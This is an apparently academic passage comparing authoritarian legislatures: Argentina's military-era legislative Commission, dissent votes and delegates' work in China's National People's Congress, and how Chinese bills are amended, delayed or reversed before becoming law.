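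The Commission's complete archive survives. It takes up 36 metres of shelving and has a folder for each bill, with early drafts, letters from interest groups, internal reports and the final opinion. Bonvecchi and Simison's percentages imply a total of about 2,100 bills between April 1976 and December 1983. Simison compares the results with the equivalent figures for Brazil's Congress.

| Bills from the executive | Argentina's Commission | Brazil's Congress |
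|---|---|---|
| Did not become law | 23% | 8% |
| Explicitly rejected | 3% | 1.35% |
| Changes suggested | 49% | 43% |

Bonvecchi and Simison describe the 23% as rejected, but the figure includes every bill that did not become law. The Commission explicitly rejected only 3%. Others went back to the ministry or were withdrawn, and some may have lost their sponsor's interest. The share of bills that the Commission stopped must therefore lie between 3% and 23%. Brazil's 8% also needs correcting, because it leaves out the decree-laws. If we add 118 decree-laws to every 100 bills, Congress stopped at most 8 measures out of 218, or about 4%.

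The junta accepted 82% of the Commission's recommendations on significant bills. Bonvecchi and Simison think it did so because overruling the Commission could have led to deadlock. The figure may somewhat overstate the Commission's influence, since officers who knew what the junta would refuse had little reason to recommend it.

Economic bills met the most resistance. The Commission recommended approval for 84% of the significant bills in the budget subcommittee, usually with changes, and rejected 16%. Bills that affected the division of money or power between the provinces and the national government had similar results.

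In March 1979, President Jorge Videla's government proposed a new system for sharing revenue with the provinces. The governors, who were officers themselves, objected in letters and in meetings with the Commission's members. Bonvecchi and Simison (2026), in *Legislating with the autocrat*, report that the Commission rejected a crucial part of the bill and that the final law left it out. Perez Quiroga (2026), in a review of *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism*, says the law did the opposite of what the government had proposed and credits the air force with the reversal. The case is good evidence of constraint because the archive contains both the original bill and the objections to it.

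### Why the Commission could refuse

Bonvecchi and Simison begin their explanation with the balance of power among the services. Each had its own troops, commanders and career paths, so none could force its will on the others without risking retaliation. Each therefore wanted a way to block the others' bills, and the Commission provided one. The president could not dismiss its members. Their commanders could, but replacing a delegation might upset the balance among factions within the service. Magaloni's objection that legislators answer to whoever appoints them applies to these officers too, but three rival commanders appointed them.

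Bonvecchi and Simison (2026), in *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism*, extend the argument to Brazil and to Spain under Francisco Franco. They expect a "reviser" legislature, which amends and rejects many bills, where factions are balanced. Where one faction dominates, they expect a "notary" legislature, which may amend bills but rarely rejects them. Spain is their example of a notary legislature. In 1957, members of the Spanish Cortes proposed 44 amendments to a bill on taxes and spending, and Franco refused most of them. Bonvecchi and Simison place Brazil between the two types because the balance among its military factions kept shifting.

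Novaro (2026), in *Una dictadura sin dictadores*, accepts that the Argentine officers kept to their rules but disputes the reason. He thinks they did so because they feared open fighting within the armed forces. He considers the factions weak, since officers changed sides from one issue to the next and no faction kept its leader and programme until the end. Brazil's army, by contrast, always had strong and fairly long-serving commanders.

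The two accounts differ on how strong the Commission's backers were, but in both, nobody in Argentina could easily punish the Commission. Brazil's presidents could punish Congress with little difficulty, at least in 1968 and 1977. A legislature might therefore be able to refuse because it has a powerful backer, or because its opponents are too divided to act against it. Perez Quiroga's summary of the Brazilian case, in which Congress had more influence when the officers in government were less united, fits the second explanation.

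The Commission probably added something to the services' power, though nobody can say how many of its changes the junta would have made on its own. The services' commanders already sat in the junta and might have blocked these bills without a commission. But the junta decided most matters by majority, so two commanders could outvote the third. It also overruled almost 18% of the Commission's recommendations, so the two bodies evidently did not always agree. In addition, the Commission let governors and companies object before a bill reached the commanders.

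### Voters without troops

Brazil's Congress suggested changes to almost as many bills as Argentina's Commission did, so independent power behind a legislature does not explain everything. Opposition members made up 32% of the deputies whose amendments or alternative texts to the executive's bills won the Chamber's approval. These figures do not show how large the changes were, but Simison compares banking and rents, two subjects on which both regimes wanted reform.

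The Argentine officers were more obstructive on banking. The Commission discussed the government's bill at length, heard many interest groups, and changed the bill substantially, against the economic team's intentions. In Brazil, a banking reform had been stuck in Congress for more than fourteen years before the coup, but the new military government got one through in less than a year.

On rents, the positions were reversed. Both governments wanted to end rent controls, and their bills banned future intervention in rents. Brazil's Congress removed the ban and passed a law that favoured tenants. When the executive sent another rent bill in 1974, the debate took almost five years, and citizens wrote to their legislators demanding protection as voters. In 1977 the government issued a decree-law on rents without waiting for Congress. Still, several years after Institutional Act No. 5, Congress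 had delayed a bill that the executive expected to pass easily. In Argentina, the Commission passed the 1976 rent law almost unchanged, including the ban, and the files contain no sign that any interest group took part.

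## China's National People's Congress: dissent votes and delegates' proposals

The formal structure of China's National People's Congress (NPC) is much like that of the Supreme Soviet. It has nearly 3,000 part-time delegates, meets once a year for about a week, and leaves most lawmaking to its Standing Committee (NPCSC). The full NPC has never voted down a proposal from the leadership, but in the late 1980s its delegates began to cast dissent votes, sometimes hundreds at a time. Those votes have almost disappeared since 2013.

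### How delegates win their seats and cast their votes

Chinese citizens vote directly only for township and county congresses. County congresses elect the municipal ones, municipal congresses elect the provincial ones, and provincial congresses elect the NPC. According to Manion's *Authoritarian Parochialism* (2013), committees led by the Communist Party vet the candidates and decide which names go on the ballot. Campaigning is illegal. In the township and county elections of 2001 to 2003, voters nominated slightly more than half of the winners, although some of those nominations were probably not genuine. The party can manipulate the higher, indirect elections more easily, and one of Manion's interviewees called manipulation there "less difficult and more extreme."

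Voting no used to be conspicuous. In 1988 Liu Yiu-chu, a lawyer from Hong Kong, caused a stir by abstaining from the votes on the membership of all seven NPC committees, because nobody had told delegates how the names were chosen. One of the lists passed by nearly 2,900 votes to 8, with 69 abstentions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *History Made in Beijing*, the official news agency reported, apparently with some pride, that for the first time no committee had won unanimous approval.

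The NPC began using electronic voting machines in 1990. The totals appear on a screen in the hall, but the public never learns how any delegate voted. Electronic voting is more private than a show of hands, though delegates still press their buttons beside colleagues. Outsiders also can't check whether the machines record individual votes. Manion found that delegates in local congresses often still vote by a show of hands on everything except appointments.

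China Justice Observer's *Chinese Courts and the Legislature* (2020), which draws on work by the legal scholar Hou Xinyi, dates the first few dissent votes on the Supreme People's Court's annual report to 1986 and links their later growth to electronic voting. If that is right, delegates had earlier voted unanimously partly because they feared being seen to dissent. But dissent remained rare on the government's own report, which always won more than 97% of the vote between 1999 and 2008, while the court's report usually won less than 80%.

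### The protest votes

In April 1992 the NPC voted on the Three Gorges Dam, a Yangtze River project that would force more than a million people to move. The State Council, China's cabinet, had endorsed the dam unanimously in January. According to Our China Story's *China passed report on construction of Three Gorges Dam*, 1,767 delegates voted for it, 177 voted against, 664 abstained and 25 did not vote, which means almost a third withheld their support.

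Human Rights Watch's *The Three Gorges Dam in China* notes that delegates dissented despite the government's efforts to suppress debate. But China's leaders had argued about the dam for decades, so a delegate who opposed it was taking a position that some powerful people had also held. The dissent did not stop the project, and a trial resettlement scheme began the following year.

After that, delegates aimed most of their protest at the annual reports of the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution service. In 1997, 40% withheld support from the prosecutors' report and a third from the court's. Delegates were angry about crime and corruption. The Independent's *Congress protests at China's rising crime* describes a murmur spreading through the hall as the figures appeared on the screen. In 2001, more than a third again withheld support from the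 two reports, and a quarter withheld it from a budget that raised defence spending by 17.7%. Premier Zhu Rongji told journalists the results were "quite serious", according to The Irish Times' *Chinese parliament sends signal to party*.

In March 2013, while smog covered Beijing, 850 delegates voted against the proposed members of the NPC's environment committee and 125 abstained. The South China Morning Post's *New environmental team booed amid pollution woes* reports that most delegates gave the result a long boo, then applauded when the list passed anyway.

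None of these votes defeated anything, but the dissent on court reports changed how the Supreme People's Court behaved. In December 1998, after its worst vote up to then, the court issued guidelines on accepting the NPC's supervision. It set up an office to keep in touch with delegates, appointed some of them as court supervisors, and sent its president to visit delegates before the annual session. It also made its report easier to read, and it now consults delegates before drafting the report and revises it after they discuss it.

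This fits Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, since the court tries to address delegates' objections before they vote. It is also a modest case of constraint, because the court would hardly have sought delegates' support so carefully if they had no vote. A poor result risked little beyond embarrassment and an unflattering comparison with the government and the prosecutors. However, the changes mostly concern how the court presents itself to delegates, and they are not evidence that judges decided cases differently.

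### Two defeats

In April 1999 the NPC Standing Committee rejected a State Council bill to amend the Highway Law so that a national fuel tax could replace hundreds of tolls and fees that local officials collected from drivers. The bill needed 78 votes to pass. According to the South China Morning Post's *Snub for Zhu as fuel tax proposal rejected*, 77 members voted in favour, 6 voted against and 42 abstained.

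Only six members had voted no. *Gesetzesvorlage der Regierung verfehlt Mehrheit im Ständigen Ausschuß des NVK* explains that the bill failed because it needed an absolute majority of all 154 members. The 42 members who abstained and the 29 who were absent or did not vote therefore had the same effect as members who voted no, so members could defeat the premier's bill without openly opposing it.

One of their two main complaints was that farmers would pay the tax on fuel for machinery that never used a highway, and the draft offered them no relief. The other, from members who spoke for local interests, was that the change was a retreat to central planning. Tolls brought local governments a good deal of money, and under the new system the central government would collect the tax and pass on a share. The dispute was therefore largely between the central government and local officials, much like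 the Argentine governors' fight over revenue in 1979.

That May, a Chinese newspaper article predicted that the bill would eventually pass with some modification (reprinted in translation in the China Sustainable Energy Program's *China Clippings*, 1999). The NPCSC did pass the amendments later that year, according to the South China Morning Post's *NPC drives through controversial highway tax amendments*. The defeat constrained the government, but its only clear effect was a delay of some months. The government had also misjudged the vote, falling one supporter short. If the bill had passed, the same 48 no votes and abstentions would have attracted far less attention.

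The second defeat came on 14 February 2001, when the people's congress of Shenyang, a large city in the northeast, rejected the annual report of the city's intermediate court. No people's congress had ever rejected a report from a court or prosecutor's office before. China Justice Observer describes the rejection as a great shock to courts throughout China. The rejection also gave the Supreme People's Court another reason to take care over its own report.

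The rejection does not seem to have alarmed the national leadership. CCTV's *China's NPC tightening supervisory powers*, an official news agency article, presented the rejection as an example of congresses supervising officials more strictly. If national leaders want local courts to behave better, they may welcome a city congress embarrassing one of them.

In a similar case on 4 February 2026, 267 delegates in Huangyan district, Zhejiang province, voted on 16 investment projects that their government had proposed, according to Old North Whale Review's *How a Chinese Local Congress Said No*. They rejected a sports complex and a water-control scheme, each with a budget of more than a billion yuan, and added a national highway to the list. The article presents the vote less as a political opening than as a way to stop officials from committing money the district doesn't have. That would still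 constrain the district government, but it would also suit any higher authority worried about local debt.

### How dissent shrank after 2013

Before the NPC's 2026 session, NPC Observer (2026), a website that follows the Chinese legislature, predicted that delegates would approve every document put to them. They did, with very few dissent votes. The table compares some of those results, which Changhao (2026) collected, with earlier ones. The 2007 figures come from Time's *The National People's Congress*.

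| Vote in the full NPC | For | Against | Abstaining | Share dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gorges Dam, 1992 | 1,767 | 177 | 664 | 32% |
| Supreme People's Court report, 2007 | 2,395 | 359 | 127 | 17% |
| Budget, 2007 | 2,532 | 220 | 131 | 12% |
| End of presidential term limits, 2018 | 2,958 | 2 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Supreme People's Court report, 2019 | 2,725 | 156 | 67 | 7.6% |
| Procuratorate report, 2019 | 2,843 | 71 | 31 | 3.5% |
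| Supreme People's Court report, 2026 | 2,703 | 44 | 15 | 2.1% |
| Procuratorate report, 2026 | 2,726 | 23 | 13 | 1.3% |
| Budget, 2026 | 2,745 | 11 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Ethnic Unity Law, 2026 | 2,756 | 3 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Government work report, 2026 | 2,759 | 1 | 2 | 0.1% |

The pattern of the remaining dissent suggests that delegates are still expressing an opinion. They cast 165 dissent votes on the 11 items in the 2026 session. If these had been random mistakes, each item would have drawn about 15, but the court's report drew 59 and the government's drew 3. The legal institutions also drew the most dissent in the 1990s and 2000s.

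They also seem to choose safe targets. A poor result embarrasses judges and prosecutors but does not challenge the party's leader. The Ethnic Unity Law, by contrast, wrote into law Xi Jinping's own policy towards ethnic minorities, which NPC Observer describes as assimilationist. Only six delegates voted against it or abstained, although hundreds of NPC delegates belong to ethnic minorities. The vote is weak evidence that nearly all of those minority delegates supported the law.

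The 2018 session allows a better comparison because the same delegates voted on a very sensitive matter and a fairly safe one within days of each other. They voted 2,958 to 2, with 3 abstentions and one invalid ballot, to remove the limit of two consecutive presidential terms, allowing Xi to stay in office after 2023. Figures in Caixin Global's *Legislators' Disapproval of Supreme Court Work Report Grows Slightly* (2019) suggest that about 6% of them withheld support from the prosecutors' report. Dissent was more than 30 times as common on that routine report as on the removal of a formal limit on the ruler's power. Some delegates may sincerely have wanted Xi to stay, but caution probably explains much of the gap.

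The decline over time is harder to explain. Xi became party leader in late 2012 and president in March 2013, when more than 600 delegates voted against the court's report. About 180 voted against that year's report in 2017, according to Caixin Global's *High Work Report Approval Rating Should Not Derail Push for Judicial Reform* (2017), and 44 did in 2026. Caixin Global links the drop by 2017 to the anti-corruption campaign that took off in 2013. Delegates had protested about corruption for years, so some may simply have been more satisfied.

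But satisfaction with the campaign would not explain why dissent on the budget also fell, from a quarter of delegates in 2001 to 12% in 2007 and 0.6% in 2026. The campaign could also have frightened delegates, many of whom are officials or business people with something to lose from an investigation. The court's efforts to win delegates over are not a convincing explanation either, because they began more than 14 years before the 2013 vote.

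The party might have picked more obedient delegates when new terms began in 2018 and 2023. But this can't explain the first large drop, because the delegates elected in 2013 were still serving in 2017. Most of the people who cast those 600 votes must have either changed their minds about the court or decided that voting no was no longer wise. The vote totals don't show which, and the NPC did not publish delegates' reasons for voting no in 2017.

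The leadership has lost information as a result. In 2001 Zhu could learn from the totals that a quarter of the delegates were unhappy with his budget, but a premier who sees one vote against his report learns almost nothing about what the other delegates think. It is less clear that the NPC lost any power over policy, because the dam went ahead and the reports passed even when dissent was high. The totals also don't show what happened before the vote. *Rory Truex ’07 Examines China’s Authoritarian Rule* (Reiss 2023) reports that Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, found that 48% of China's laws miss the period set for them in legislative plans.

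### What NPC delegates ask for and what they gain

Delegates also submit proposals, and their proposals are less passive than their votes. In *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), Truex compares what NPC delegates propose with what citizens want and finds what he calls "representation within bounds." Delegates take up local and material needs, and their proposals match public concerns fairly well on subjects the party does not consider sensitive, but they avoid political reform.

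This pattern fits the idea that a legislature gives rulers information. The party learns what people want from schools, hospitals or roads without letting delegates organise around demands for free elections. The pattern also limits what an outsider can learn from the proposals. If no delegate asks for political reform, the reason may be that citizens don't want it or that delegates know better than to mention it.

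A seat can also benefit a delegate's company. More than 500 delegates in the NPC that sat from 2008 to 2012 headed companies. In *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament* (2014), Truex compared companies whose heads held seats with other Chinese companies. He weighted the other companies so that, on average, they matched the delegates' companies on financial measures from before the term began. A seat added 1.5 percentage points a year to a company's returns and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin.

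Truex attributes most of this gain to reputation rather than to influence over policy. Banks, customers and officials take a seat as a sign that the company has political backing. His method adjusts only for differences he could measure, so part of the gain may reflect the party's skill at choosing people whose companies were about to do well. Still, the result is good evidence of co-optation without changes to policy. The gain also gives delegates a financial reason not to annoy the people who control the next nomination.

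### What local delegates do between meetings

Manion studied lower-level congresses, where delegates live among the people they represent. Between 2007 and 2009 she and her Chinese colleagues surveyed 5,130 delegates in 49 township, county and municipal congresses in Zhejiang, Hunan and Anhui. She also interviewed 65 delegates, officials and scholars in five provinces.

In the survey, Manion asked delegates which of three descriptions of their role came closest to their own view. About 60% chose siding with the majority of their constituents, because constituents best understand their own interests. Another 23% chose obeying the party, and 17% chose using their own judgement. Half named solving practical problems for ordinary people as their most important duty. Fewer than 2% named explaining official policy, although a study based on interviews from around 1990 had found that delegates saw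 this as their main job.

Most of the problems were local. Infrastructure, especially roads, made up 26% of the complaints township delegates described and 19% of those county delegates described. Farming, housing and pollution were also common. Complaints about local officials made up less than 5% at either level. Township and county delegates said they acted on more than three-quarters of the problems people brought them, while municipal delegates, whom voters do not elect directly, acted on fewer than half.

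Little of this work takes place in the meetings, which last a few days at most. Delegates can submit a formal motion if at least ten of them sign it, but congress leaders control the agenda and allow only about a fifth of motions onto it. Motions that reach the agenda nearly always pass, but only half of the delegates who had one there said the government had dealt with the problem successfully.

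Other suggestions need no co-signers and can be very brief. Manion sat in on a group of 17 township delegates in 1999 and counted roughly one proposal or criticism for every two minutes they spoke. One delegate complained that the township's financial report had "so much detail—but no numbers."

Delegates get more done by going to see officials. In one county, a plan to widen a road would have raised fees in a township. The township's delegates asked the highway department and then the transport department to change the plan, but both refused. A congress official suggested that they see the deputy head of the county government, who found their case persuasive. The county did not widen the road.

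### Whether these demands constrain anyone

If the county would otherwise have widened that road, its delegates constrained the county government without needing a vote. But the evidence is one delegate's account of a success, and someone else might have raised the same objection. Manion's survey does not establish that governments changed their plans either. She compared delegates' answers about how often people contacted them with residents' answers, and the two roughly agreed, but this supports only the figures on contacts.

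Delegates are confident of their influence. About 87% said the government paid attention to their congress, and several told Manion that it had to, because the law lets them remove government leaders. She thinks they overestimate their influence. The party decides who gets, keeps and loses every important local post, so a county leader has little reason to fear a vote in the congress.

She argues that local leaders listen because of how their superiors judge them. The party gives officials points for results such as economic growth, but serious unrest can cancel out those achievements. A delegate who warns a local leader that a village is furious about a road is therefore helping that leader avoid unrest that could damage their career. On this account, delegates depend on Beijing for their influence. They help the national leadership control local officials, but this arrangement gives them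 no power over the national leadership itself.

Delegates may not be essential even for that purpose, since officials can also learn of discontent from petitions and protests, as Williamson and Magaloni point out. To measure what delegates add, researchers could compare how often the same government deals with similar complaints raised by delegates and by petition. If the rates were equal, officials would be learning little from the congress that they could not learn elsewhere.

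A government may change a decision because delegates gave it new information or because refusing them would hurt it. Both count as constraint, but a government that only finds delegates' information useful can ignore them whenever it would rather not change course. Manion asked a township delegate, who had cited the power to recall government leaders, whether delegates had recalled any nearby. "No—but by law we can recall them," the delegate replied. Officials might still worry about a recall, but the party would have to approve it first.

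## China's lawmaking before the vote: amendments, delays and reversals

Ministries have often argued over a bill's text for years before China's legislators vote on it. Since 2008 the authorities have published many drafts, so researchers can compare what the government approved with what became law. These comparisons provide evidence that vote totals can't, but only for bills whose drafts the authorities chose to publish.

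### From ministry draft to final vote

Most major bills first appear on the NPCSC's five-year legislative plan, which lists the most urgent ones in Category I. Jiang (2023) found in *The Logic of Statute Ambiguity* that the plans since 1993 assigned 59% of projects to the State Council or its departments. Most of the rest went to NPC committees and the NPCSC itself.

A ministry writes the first draft of a government bill, which lets it shape the text before rival ministries see it. The State Council's legal staff then send the draft to other ministries, collect their objections and revise it, sometimes over several years. In the period Jiang describes, these staff could not impose a settlement because their office ranked no higher than the ministries. If ministries still disagreed, the staff could refer the dispute upwards or write a clause vague enough for everyone to accept. The bill then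 needs the approval of the State Council's Executive Meeting, which the premier chairs.

A 1991 party document also requires the Politburo or its Standing Committee, the two small bodies at the top of the party, to approve political laws and important economic and administrative laws before they go to the legislature. Constitutional amendments and a few especially important laws go to the full Central Committee as well. The document sets out no formal party review for other laws. Party leaders receive a short report on the bill's purpose, its main problems and the points they need to decide, rather than the full draft. An internal party document from 2016 left this arrangement largely intact, according to specialists who know its contents.

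The NPCSC normally reads a bill at three sessions. At the first, the drafters explain the bill, and members discuss it in small groups while ministry officials listen and answer questions. The NPCSC's legal staff then collect opinions from ministries, provinces, experts and, if the draft is public, citizens. The NPC's Law Committee uses these opinions to revise the text before the second reading and again before the third. Members then vote on the final version. Jiang counts only two bills that failed in an NPCSC vote, one in 1989 and the fuel-tax bill in 1999.

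According to NPC Observer's *How Long Did It Take the 13th NPC to Pass a Law?*, an unwritten rule requires the parties to settle nearly all the issues before the second reading. The wait between the first two readings is therefore about twice as long as between the last two. Of the 110 bills passed in the 2018–2023 NPC term, 51 had three readings and took 9.8 months on average. Another 36 had two readings, 19 had one, and 4 had more than three.

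The rules also allow the NPCSC to legislate quickly. In 2020 it gave the Hong Kong National Security Law both of its readings within 12 days. It does not have to publish a bill, or even disclose that the bill exists, before passing it.

Many NPCSC members once worked for the ministries whose bills they examine. Jiang found that 57 of the 175 members in the term that began in 2018 had served in State Council departments. A ministry that has lost an argument in the State Council may ask its former minister, who now sits on an NPC committee, to raise the same objection there, according to a State Council source Jiang quotes. The political scientist Murray Scot Tanner interviewed the source for a 1999 book.

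### Changes that the legislature undid

Ordinary amendments are ambiguous evidence of constraint, because they may only correct wording or make concessions the government had planned all along. A reversion is harder to dismiss, because the final law restores a rule that the executive had considered and chosen to replace before the bill reached the legislature.

A comparison of 45 government bills passed between 2008 and 2023 found 158 reversions in 40 of the bills. It used three versions of each bill: the draft the State Council published for comment, the draft the NPCSC published after its first reading, and the final law. Differences between the first two versions show what the executive changed before it sent the bill to the legislature, while those between the last two show what changed afterwards.

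The comparison first had to work out which articles corresponded, since drafters often renumber and move them. It split each bill into articles and matched them across versions by cosine similarity. In the simplest form of this method, a program counts how often each word appears in two articles, treats the counts as two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and calculates

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

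The score is 1 if the two articles use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no words. An article's best match is the article in the next version with the highest score.

A matched article counts as a reversion only if the executive changed its substance between the first and second versions and the final law restored the original content. Suppose a published draft requires yearly safety inspections of factories. If the State Council changes this to every three years before sending the bill to the NPCSC, and the final law requires yearly inspections, that counts as one reversion.

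Bills on health, safety and the environment had the most reversions. The reversions most often concerned who or what the law covers, which agency has authority, what counts as an offence and how heavy the penalty is. Companies and ministries care a great deal about such questions, so these reversions seem substantive rather than editorial. Tax bills had almost none. Ministries may have agreed on tax before those bills reached the legislature, or the State Council may have made the final decision.

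The sample has a serious gap because the State Council had published its own drafts of only 45 of the 92 separate government bills the legislature passed in these years. Relatively few of those 45 dealt with foreign affairs and security, were co-sponsored by another state body, had low priority or came from the term that began in 2008. We therefore know least about foreign affairs and security, where the leadership is probably most reluctant to accept changes.

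It is also hard to say whether 158 reversals is a lot without knowing how many substantive changes the executive made to these bills. The legislative stage would have undone about half of them if there were 300, but only about 3% if there were 5,000.

The texts also do not show who wanted each reversion. Ministry officials attend the NPCSC's discussions, and Jiang found that the Law Committee often consults the ministry that drafted the bill. Some reversions may therefore be cases where the government changed its own mind, as it might have done without a legislature. Researchers have to follow individual bills to find out who pushed for a change.

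### The Anti-Monopoly Law

The Anti-Monopoly Law passed in 2007, too early to be included in the 45-bill comparison, but Jiang traces a reversion in it step by step. The government set up a drafting team in 1994, and ministries spent years arguing over whether China needed a competition law. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, other members pressed it to pass one, and the argument shifted to who would enforce the law and against whom.

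Three agencies wanted to enforce China's Anti-Monopoly Law. The State Administration for Industry and Commerce already policed unfair competition. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, controlled prices. The Ministry of Commerce reviewed foreign takeovers, but only under a ministerial rule, so it had the most to gain from a new law. The ministry and the State Administration were supposed to draft the law together, but each wrote its own draft and named itself as the sole enforcer.

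In March 2004 the Ministry of Commerce submitted its version to the State Council's legal office, which consulted other ministries. The State Council approved a heavily revised draft in June 2006 and sent it to the NPCSC. The table shows what happened to the three main disputes.

| Dispute | Ministry's draft, 2004 | State Council's draft, 2006 | Final law, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the law | The Ministry of Commerce | An authority for the State Council to choose later | Same as in 2006 |
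| Industries with their own regulator | No exemption | The industry's regulator acts first, under its own rules | Exemption removed |
| Which mergers companies must report | Low threshold | High threshold | No threshold; the State Council sets it later |

The second row shows the reversion. China's telecoms, railway, electricity and banking companies were mostly state-owned, and their regulators did not want another agency interfering. Under the State Council's draft, an industry regulator would handle monopoly cases wherever existing rules gave it that power. The new competition authority could step in only if the regulator failed to investigate, and would still have to consult it.

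The Ministry of Commerce and the competition lawyers who had worked on the bill could not stop this exemption in the State Council, but they had another chance in the legislature. NPCSC members debated the exemption, academics criticised it, and supporters of a broader law took their case to the press. The NPCSC dropped the exemption and passed the law on 30 August 2007 with 150 of 153 votes, a total that does not reflect the long fight over the text.

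The regulators' defeat was only partial, however. The final law did not specify whether it overrode industry-specific rules, or who had the final say in those industries. An article added to the law promised to protect the lawful business of state-controlled industries vital to the economy or national security. Both sides could cite this article, because its next paragraph forbade the same companies to exploit their dominant position at consumers' expense.

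Jiang argues that China's leaders use vague wording of this kind to get laws passed without making any powerful ministry a clear loser. The ministries then keep fighting over how to apply the law. In this case the three agencies ended up sharing enforcement, and settling their duties took more than a year of bargaining. Officials had studied or drafted more than 40 regulations to implement the law, but when it came into force in 2008 the State Council issued only one, on mergers. Other ministries had a say in that regulation too, and it shrank from 19 articles to 5.

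The legislative stage clearly changed the text the State Council had approved, but how much it changed the treatment of state companies is less clear because industry ministries kept using their own rules.

### Ministries that lost the first round

The Environmental Protection Law of 2014 began as a weak draft written inside the legislature. The Ministry of Environmental Protection had proposed much stronger rules, but the NPC's environment committee mostly ignored them and wrote a bill more acceptable to the economic planning agency and local governments. The ministry could fully see how far the draft fell short of its proposals only when the NPCSC published it after its first reading in August 2012. The ministry then published a detailed criticism, which won support from experts, campaigners and allies in the bureaucracy.

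Severe air pollution covered much of China in 2013. That October, according to NPC Observer, the NPCSC expanded a limited amendment into a complete overhaul, and the bill needed a fourth reading. The final law was much closer to what the ministry had wanted.

An NPC committee wrote the draft that a ministry then attacked, so this case doesn't show the legislature constraining the executive. The NPCSC's useful contribution was to publish the draft. We also can't tell how much the ministry would have achieved without the smog, which made a weak environmental law much harder to defend.

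A dispute over the Budget Law is easier to interpret because the Ministry of Finance had a specific aim. According to NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* (2020), the ministry drafted an amendment that deleted the clause putting the central bank in charge of managing the national treasury, which would in effect have moved the job to the ministry itself. Experts and legislators objected, and a later version restored the clause. The amendment passed in 2014 after four readings and 32 months in the legislature.

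### Whether officials or the public cause the changes

Two larger comparisons of bills with final laws have tried to explain why some bills change more than others. They reach different conclusions.

The first study covers 167 bills that passed between 2008 and 2022. It measures how much of the original text survives and finds a moderately high level of amendment. Bills changed more when more ministries and provinces took part in the legislative stage, but the study did not confirm any effect of public opinion. It excludes 200 bills that the government introduced in packages, which mostly made tiny changes to existing laws. The average amount of change is therefore higher than it would be for all legislation.

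Yang and colleagues compared 133 bills from 2008 to 2023 with the laws that followed. They found that bills changed more when the party paid attention to them and when the public was concerned, and less when responsibility within the bureaucracy was fragmented.

The two results on bureaucracy may be compatible. When many ministries send in opinions, the Law Committee has plenty of reasons to revise a text, but if authority over the subject is split among those ministries, they may also block one another's revisions. A study that measures participation would not necessarily detect the effect of fragmentation, or vice versa.

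One possible explanation for the disagreement over public opinion is that public anger affects bills through ministries. Suppose a food scandal leads five more ministries to comment on a bill, and their comments cause the revisions. An analysis that compares bills with the same number of ministries involved would find little effect of public opinion, even though the scandal led to the revisions.

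The measures also differ. The first comparison uses short sequences of text that appear in both versions, while Yang and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If legislators replace "may" with "must" in the sentence "The ministry may fine a company that hides an accident," the edit distance is one word out of ten. But three of the sentence's eight three-word sequences contain "may", so by the other measure more than a third of the sentence has changed. This difference could affect which bills appear heavily amended.

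Neither measure captures how important a change is. Replacing "may" with "must" could cost companies a fortune, whereas a rewritten preamble might affect nobody.

Jiang's dissertation offers a rough check on both studies by looking at whom the legislature itself credited for revisions. The Law Committee's reports on bills from 1993 to 2021 recorded 6,318 revisions. The committee attributed 42% of these to ministries, provinces and other official bodies, 11% to experts and 8% to the public. About 40% fall into none of these groups. Although the committee has reasons to exaggerate how much it listens to citizens, it credited official bodies with five times as many revisions as the public. An influence as small as 8% could be real but hard to detect in 167 bills.

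### Laws that arrive years late

Truex found that 48% of Chinese laws miss their planned period and about 12% take more than ten years to pass, according to the abstract of his *Authoritarian Gridlock?*, which NPC Observer published. He argues that a bill can stall for years while powerful officials in the ruling coalition disagree, then move when the public suddenly starts paying attention to the problem.

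Most of this delay happens before the legislature gets the bill. Jiang timed 230 Category I bills that were listed in the plans of 1993 to 2018 and had passed by October 2021. On average, they took 2.74 years from the announcement of the plan to reach the legislature and another 0.72 years to pass. These averages exclude bills that never passed, so the delay across all planned bills is probably longer.

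The legislature could still contribute to delay indirectly, even though these figures appear to show that it is not the cause. Under Chinese law, the legislature must drop a bill that major disagreements have held up for two years, and a failed bill would embarrass leaders who had approved it. The State Council therefore has a reason to hold a bill back until objections are unlikely. Some of the 2.74 years may reflect this caution, although disagreements among ministries would cause long delays even in a country without a legislature.

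Truex uses the Food Safety Law as his main case. Yang and colleagues also studied it and found that competition between agencies had produced an ambiguous draft. Public concern then weakened the agencies' control over the bill and made agreement easier. Concern peaked in September 2008, when news broke that milk powder containing the industrial chemical melamine had made babies ill across China. The NPCSC passed the law in February 2009.

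The legislature deserves only part of the credit for this. Parents would have been furious about the milk powder even without an NPC, and the government would have had to respond. The legislature gave that response its legal form and probably affected some of the details.

Public attention can also slow a bill down. The legislature delayed the Property Law in 2005, after critics attacked its protection of private property as a betrayal of socialism, and passed it in 2007. NPC Observer reports that the law went through eight readings, a record that only the Civil Code of 2020 has matched. Both cases fit Truex's view that division and public attention matter, but attention sped up one bill and helped delay the other.

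### The lawmaking power the NPC gave away in 1985

The legislature can amend or delay only the measures that the government submits to it. For forty years the State Council had permission to make some economic rules without submitting them.

The NPC granted this permission in April 1985, early in China's market reforms. Wang Hanbin, who headed the NPCSC's legal staff, gave delegates the official reasons in *关于“授权国务院在经济体制改革和对外开放方面可以制定暂行的规定或者条例的决定(草案)”的说明* (Wang 1985). He said the reforms raised new problems that the country had too little experience to write laws for, but practical work could not wait. The State Council would therefore issue provisional rules, and the legislature would later turn the successful ones into law. His example was a tax break for foreign investors in coastal cities that went beyond what existing tax law allowed.

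The permission covered only economic reform and opening to the outside world, so criminal law, for instance, stayed with the legislature. The State Council's rules could depart from particular provisions of existing laws but not from their basic principles. However, the decision set no deadline for turning provisional rules into law.

Many of them stayed provisional for a very long time. The State Council's interim regulations governed value-added tax until the end of 2025. BusinessWorld's *China approves VAT law taking effect in 2026* puts the tax at about 38% of national tax revenue in 2023. The law that replaced the regulations appeared in Category I of four successive five-year plans, according to NPC Observer's *Value-Added Tax Law of the People’s Republic of China*. The first of those plans dates from 2008. The bill had its first reading in December 2022 and passed two years later.

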